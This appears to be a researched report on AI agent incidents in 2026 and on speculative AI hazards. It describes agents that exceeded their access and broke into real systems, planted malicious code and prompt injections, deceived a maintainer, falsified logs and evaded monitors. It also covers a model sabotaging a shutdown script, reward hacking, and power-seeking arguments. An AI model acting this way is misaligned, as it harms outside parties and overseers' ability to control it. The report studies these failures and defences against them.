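The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes one cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

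Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The nine Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent, and the percentage is a poor guide to what would happen in another test.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also tried to plant prompt injections for other AI systems. AISI found no resulting harm, but believes that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

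### Comparing the causes

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Restricted, but agents found a way through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Developers' usual safeguards | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Problem with the task | Models had never solved 198 tasks | Some runs could not reach the intended target | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
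| Agents' behaviour | Cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Persistence that led to deception |
| Missed warning or check | Warnings from late May onwards | Nobody verified that the tests were offline | No monitoring designed for the test |

Several causes were present in each incident, so the incidents alone can't show how much each one mattered. When OpenAI later repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the reduced safeguards mattered a great deal. Impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

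The instructions also had gaps. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes.

Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes two researchers who draw different lessons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that models from several developers behaved this way despite the developers' strong financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's point fits the missed warnings and the open connection. But Anthropic's altered transcripts support Hobbhahn, because a correct description of the setting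 would probably not have been enough to stop Mythos 5.

### What the incidents establish

The break-ins are established as real-world incidents, even though they happened during tests, because the agents entered systems belonging to real organisations and investigators traced how they got in. OpenAI's evidence about the Hugging Face break-in also matched what Hugging Face had found independently.

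The evidence that the models' own behaviour contributed to the incidents comes from tests. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent. The claim that released agents would break into outside systems during ordinary work, with their usual safeguards, has been argued but not demonstrated. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that this would happen much less often, but even a small rate could matter across millions of tasks.

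On the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI disclosed two more such incidents from its own tests, one of which involved a break-in at a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

### Limits on the outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and agreed seven questions with them. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident.

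OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text, which includes some details of how the research model was trained. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had no access to the research model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident and that they might not have noticed if its analysis was deceptive.

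*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* excluded the questions about training and safeguards that matter most for preventing another incident. METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The narrow scope is a more serious problem than OpenAI's power to redact the report and to refuse access next time. One reader commenting on the LessWrong version argued that this power means nobody should call the report independent, but that goes too far, since the report includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI and describes its own limits in detail.

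*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

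### Limiting the damage an agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for its package service, which helped supposedly separate agents communicate. It has since removed those shared credentials from new research work.

Isolating a test environment is meant to keep an agent's mistakes from affecting outside systems. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) asks the company's testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. It also asks for limits to be phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false. An agent also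 needs a way to end an impossible task, and OpenAI is expanding its use of training scores that reward stopping safely.

Making actions reversible works well against some kinds of damage. A database can keep deleted records for a few days, and a backup that the agent cannot reach can restore the rest. But nobody can undo the theft of a password or the running of malicious code on 15 strangers' computers. An agent should have to ask permission before doing anything irreversible.

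Monitoring can catch what the other measures miss, but it can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. Logs can also contain false information. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently from small trials, so companies should keep a separate record that agents cannot alter.

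Someone also needs the authority to halt the agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that let the June test continue. But OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so a response could take an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's package was available. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which gives companies a reason to skimp on it.

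OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Another model, Astra, had raised separate concerns about its hacking ability. The pause gave engineers time to strengthen the test environments, but its length is little evidence of whether they succeeded. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

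### Agents that operate physical devices

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which lets AI agents operate equipment such as microscopes and robotic arms. Each device gets a driver, software that accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also gives the agent a file describing what the device can do and which safety limits will be enforced.

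An enforced limit still applies when the model writes a bad command. But the file is based on descriptions that users write or dictate to an agent, so a wrong description might produce a wrong limit. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, had caused errors in an experiment.

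Anthropic's standard, MHS, cuts the time needed to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. This is useful, but it could leave less time for hazard analysis, and restoring a backup cannot undo an injury caused by a robotic arm. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) raises the question of how laboratories will manage permissions and monitoring. Anthropic plans to develop further safety tests with its partners before making the standard freely available.

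### Inquiries by regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. But some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Act may not cover the tests in which these break-ins happened.

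## Hazards that rest on theory, analogy or simulation

The break-ins of 2026 confirmed one fear about AI agents. Other feared events, such as machines starting a war by accident or people permanently losing the ability to correct an AI system, have no documented cases. Because a single real case would be very persuasive, reports of one spread quickly, sometimes well before there is evidence to support them.

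### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on the civil war in Libya reported that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Rešlová reproduces the panel's paragraph on the attack in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

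The passage made headlines two months later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by reporting that a drone able to choose its own targets had "attacked soldiers", and added the qualifier "if confirmed" afterwards.

The panel had claimed less than that. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons attacked the troops. The remark about connectivity describes how the weapons were programmed, and a weapon that can work without a link may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The next paragraph of the panel's report mentions "significant casualties", but in context the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge, in a generally careful analysis that Rešlová reprints, took it to refer to the troops.

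According to Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, the panel's footnote cites a single confidential source. The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). Anonymous Turkish military sources confirmed to Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but insisted that human operators had decided when to strike (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). These sources had an obvious reason to deny the story.

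Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher whose article drew attention to the passage, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it chooses its own target or a person flies it. A witness on the ground could not have told the difference, so investigators would need the drone's logs or its crew's testimony. The use of Kargu-2s in Libya is well supported, but the claim that one selected and attacked people by itself remains unsubstantiated. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are much better evidence that automated weapons can kill the wrong people.

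### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a conference in London, saying "We were training it in simulation". According to the organisers' summary of his talk, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, a drone had to destroy missile sites, with a human operator giving the final approval. It earned points for each site it destroyed, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

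On 2 June, the organisers added a correction saying Hamilton had told them he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but found no evidence that the event had occurred as described (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

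Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He has a point about the scoring. In an invented example, the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids four out of ten attacks. An obedient drone earns 60 points, and one that kills the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would make obedience the better choice, but the drone could still earn 100 by destroying the tower instead. If it also earned 10 points each time it held fire on command, obedience would earn 100 too, and the drone would have no incentive to disobey.

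This arithmetic shows only which behaviour scores best. A program would learn to kill its operator only if the simulation allowed it to target the operator and it happened to do so during training. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for such an attack instead of making it impossible. The story illustrates reward hacking, which experiments have demonstrated in other settings but which remains hypothetical for an armed drone.

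### The flash crash of 2010

The fear of accidental war at machine speed is that several automated systems could each follow their rules and together cause a disaster. The usual analogy is a stock market crash.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

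1. At 2:32 p.m., with the market already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly tried to sell them on, often to one another.
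3. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.
4. Prices fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. During one stretch of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

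The fall spread to individual shares, and some briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges and regulators later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from normal.

The cause is still in dispute. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the firm's orders made up less than 9 percent of the volume while its program ran, and that more than half of them went through as prices were rising again. In an early version of *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. But he had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest fall, so his trading is very unlikely to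 explain the whole crash.

These accounts are compatible, because one large seller, a manipulator and a crowd of fast traders could all have contributed. The crash and the rapid passing of contracts between programs both happened in live trading, but researchers have not established how much each participant contributed.

### From markets to weapons

Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, applied the comparison to weapons in *Army of None*. In what he called a "flash war", two countries' automated defences might react to each other until a minor incident became a battle that neither government had chosen.

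In a simple model of escalation, each side answers every attack with *r* times as much force, so the *n*th response is *r*ⁿ times as strong as the original attack. The exchange dies out if *r* is 0.8, but if *r* is 1.2, the twentieth response is about 38 times as strong as the original attack. Leaders have almost three weeks to intervene before that point if there is one response a day, but only 20 seconds if there is one a second. Speed leaves less time to intervene, but it makes a war larger only if the responses already tend to escalate.

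War would be more dangerous than the market in several respects. The futures exchange could pause all trading, but no authority can suspend a battle between two states, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Falling share prices also attract buyers looking for a bargain, whereas a damaged fleet doesn't attract anyone with an interest in restoring it.

Physical weapons, however, are slower than trading programs. Ships and aircraft take hours to move, and launchers run out of missiles. The comparison therefore fits missile defence and cyberattacks much better than a war as a whole. Governments can also keep people in charge of decisions that could escalate an incident. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction, whereas an automatic launch system might have treated it as real.

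The main evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes one in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But the systems were imaginary, and a single game with one group of players cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with real language models for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one of five models controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, the model could choose for each country from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a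 cyberattack.

All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most extreme was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

On the five grades of evidence, it is demonstrated in tests that those models could escalate in that game, but the implications for a real war are still argued. The models are now obsolete, the same model played every country in a run, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. Each turn represented a day, so the study tested the models' judgement and not the effect of speed.

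### The argument for lasting loss of control

A flash war would end eventually. A more extreme fear is that people might permanently lose the ability to correct or switch off AI systems. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Companies build agents that can plan and act well over long periods.
2. Some agents pursue goals that differ from what people want, because training rewards behaviour that scores well and not the intention behind it.
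3. Access, money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so these agents seek them even though nobody asked them to.
4. People fail to notice in time, or notice but cannot stop the agents, and the failure lasts.

Philosophers call the third step instrumental convergence. Suppose a machine could bring about any of ten outcomes, and its goal is equally likely to favour each one. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on keeps the other nine within reach, staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The proofs concern perfect planners and the full range of possible goals. Training does not produce goals at random, so the proofs do not show that a particular AI agent will seek power.

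By late 2026, tests strongly supported the first step. In one benchmark, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete such tasks that would take people weeks.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. The 2026 incidents showed that agents may pursue a task in ways their developers do not want, but not that any agent had a lasting goal separate from the task. An agent without such a goal that cheats on a test has no reason to continue when the test is over, whereas an agent with one might behave well until it had a better opportunity to pursue it.

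The same incidents bear on the third step, since agents obtained credentials, accounts and internet access that nobody had authorised. Investigators found that the agents did this to complete their current tasks. This supports the narrow claim that agents seek access when a task is hard to finish without it, but not the broader claim that they accumulate power for unspecified future use.

Of these hazards, a permanent loss of the ability to correct or shut down AI systems has the least evidence. In 2026, companies were slow to notice their agents' activity but could stop it once they did. Models have resisted shutdown in some tests. In 2025, the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions also told it to allow the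 shutdown, it did so in 7 of 100. Training that rewards finishing tasks could explain this behaviour even if the model has no wish to survive. Whatever the cause, sabotaging a small script is far easier than preventing a company from switching off its own computers.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith attempted to put a number on a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

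0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" by Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps to estimate a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. The method shows where people disagree, but the result depends heavily on judgement. If all six probabilities were 50 percent, the result would be under 2 percent, and if all were 90 percent, it would be 53 percent.

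### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, because organisations have to adapt and will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If they are right, dangerous behaviour should be discovered while it can do only limited damage.

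The incidents of 2026 tested part of this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise before release, during development and testing. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

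Kapoor and Narayanan think their central claim still holds. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They want defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and do not regard a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself.

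Other researchers reply that early warnings may not continue, because if agents learn to reason covertly, visible failures could decline while hidden ones become worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on safety tests only because training has taught it to game them.

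Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that debates about AI still follow the science fiction of the 1990s. That may explain why the idea of runaway superintelligence is popular, but the idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

Both camps can agree on everything known about the 2026 incidents and still disagree about whether future failures will also be visible before they become severe. Past failures are not enough to settle that question. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the record so far shows warnings and no catastrophes. But warnings help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI had several in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

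### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers do not want. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. Most of the claims use words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of a failure rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, points out that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition.

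On 20 October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

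The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company was checking their work.

Confidence that rests mainly on limited capability has to shrink as models improve. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models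 and on its overall rate of progress.

### Assurance without a failure rate

A hazard that has never occurred has no observed failure rate, and testers cannot safely cause a lasting loss of control to measure one. Engineers can still build a safety case, but it has to rest on other kinds of argument.

One argument that a system is safe is **inability**, meaning that it cannot do the harm in question. A drone without a weapon cannot shoot anyone, however bad its software is. Showing that a language model lacks an ability is harder. If it fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task, the zero-event bound puts its success rate below 1 percent, but a released model could make millions of attempts. The bound also assumes that the model was trying and that the testers knew how to get its best performance. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, doubt that such an argument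 can be strong when nobody fully understands how the model works.

A company can use **capability thresholds** to judge when the argument from inability is about to fail. It names a level of ability in advance, such as fully automating a cyberattack, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. It needs to set the threshold some distance below the dangerous level, because models may improve between tests. Thresholds also depend on accurate measurement. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, models had "saturated" the company's best task-based tests for automated research, so the tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

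McDermid and colleagues observe that these levels are not hazards in the engineering sense and compare them to what aircraft engineers call particular risks, such as an engine burst that cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers can route those lines apart without knowing how often engines burst.

As a precaution, a government could extend aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures to weapons, so that no single sensor reading or software command could start an exchange of fire. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects that nobody can sufficiently predict, and limiting the rest in duration, area and type of target. Such limits can be set without knowing the failure rate, because they cap the harm that a mistake could do. But precautions can also increase other risks. A ban on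 automatic missile defence, for instance, would reduce the danger of accidental escalation but leave ships more exposed to a real attack.

McDermid and colleagues also want to combine hazard analysis with model evaluation, because each provides information the other lacks. Developers of general-purpose models usually test what a model can do, regardless of where it will be used. Traditional safety engineers start from a particular use and ask what could go wrong there. If a model produces harmful text in a fifth of attempts to trick it, its failure rate is far above the one-in-a-million rates common in engineering, but nobody can tell how dangerous that is without knowing what the text controls.

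One published example is a language model that plans voyages for an autonomous ship. If the developer's evaluation finds that the model sometimes exploits gaps in its scoring, the ship's engineers can use hazard analysis to work out what this failure mode could cause at sea and how to guard against it. For instance, a model that earns points for saving fuel might choose a short cut through water too shallow for the ship. The engineers could then require a separate program to check every route against the chart.

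The same approach gives engineers a safety performance indicator they can track before a catastrophe occurs. For example, if several barriers stand between a model and serious harm, engineers can count how often the first one activates. However, the barriers may share a cause of failure. McDermid and colleagues are especially doubtful about relying on one AI system to assure the safety of another, since two models with the same training data may miss the same problems. Anthropic's report assesses the risks of Claude and includes Claude's review of that assessment. The review can be useful as criticism but is weak as independent evidence.

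They also suggest that regulators receive a counter-case, or "risk case", alongside the developer's safety case. This is especially useful for hazards with no recorded incidents, because a missing step in the developer's argument may be the only flaw anyone can find.

### Two ways to be wrong

People who ignore every hazard without a record will be unprepared when one first occurs, and for some hazards that could be too late to learn. But if they take every frightening argument seriously, they may spend money and attention on imaginary disasters instead of documented hazards, such as robotaxis driving past stopped school buses.

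Expected harm is hard to use for choosing between a documented hazard and a speculative one. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, and another has never happened but could kill ten million. If the second has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would kill an average of 10,000 people a year. If the chance is one in ten million, the average is one. When no evidence can distinguish between those two chances, the calculation can be used to justify giving priority to either hazard.

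Some evidence suggests that speculative fears about AI do not crowd out present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but not less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the survey answers don't show how a regulator with 20 investigators, who must choose which risks to work on, would divide their time.

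Many precautions guard against both documented and speculative hazards, which reduces the need to choose between them. Reliable logs, limits on irreversible actions and a person with the authority to stop the system would have reduced damage in past incidents and would also help against worse ones, so they deserve funding first. An expensive measure that helps only against a speculative hazard needs a stronger justification. Its supporters should identify which step of their argument lacks evidence, propose a test for that step, and set a date to review the measure using the result.
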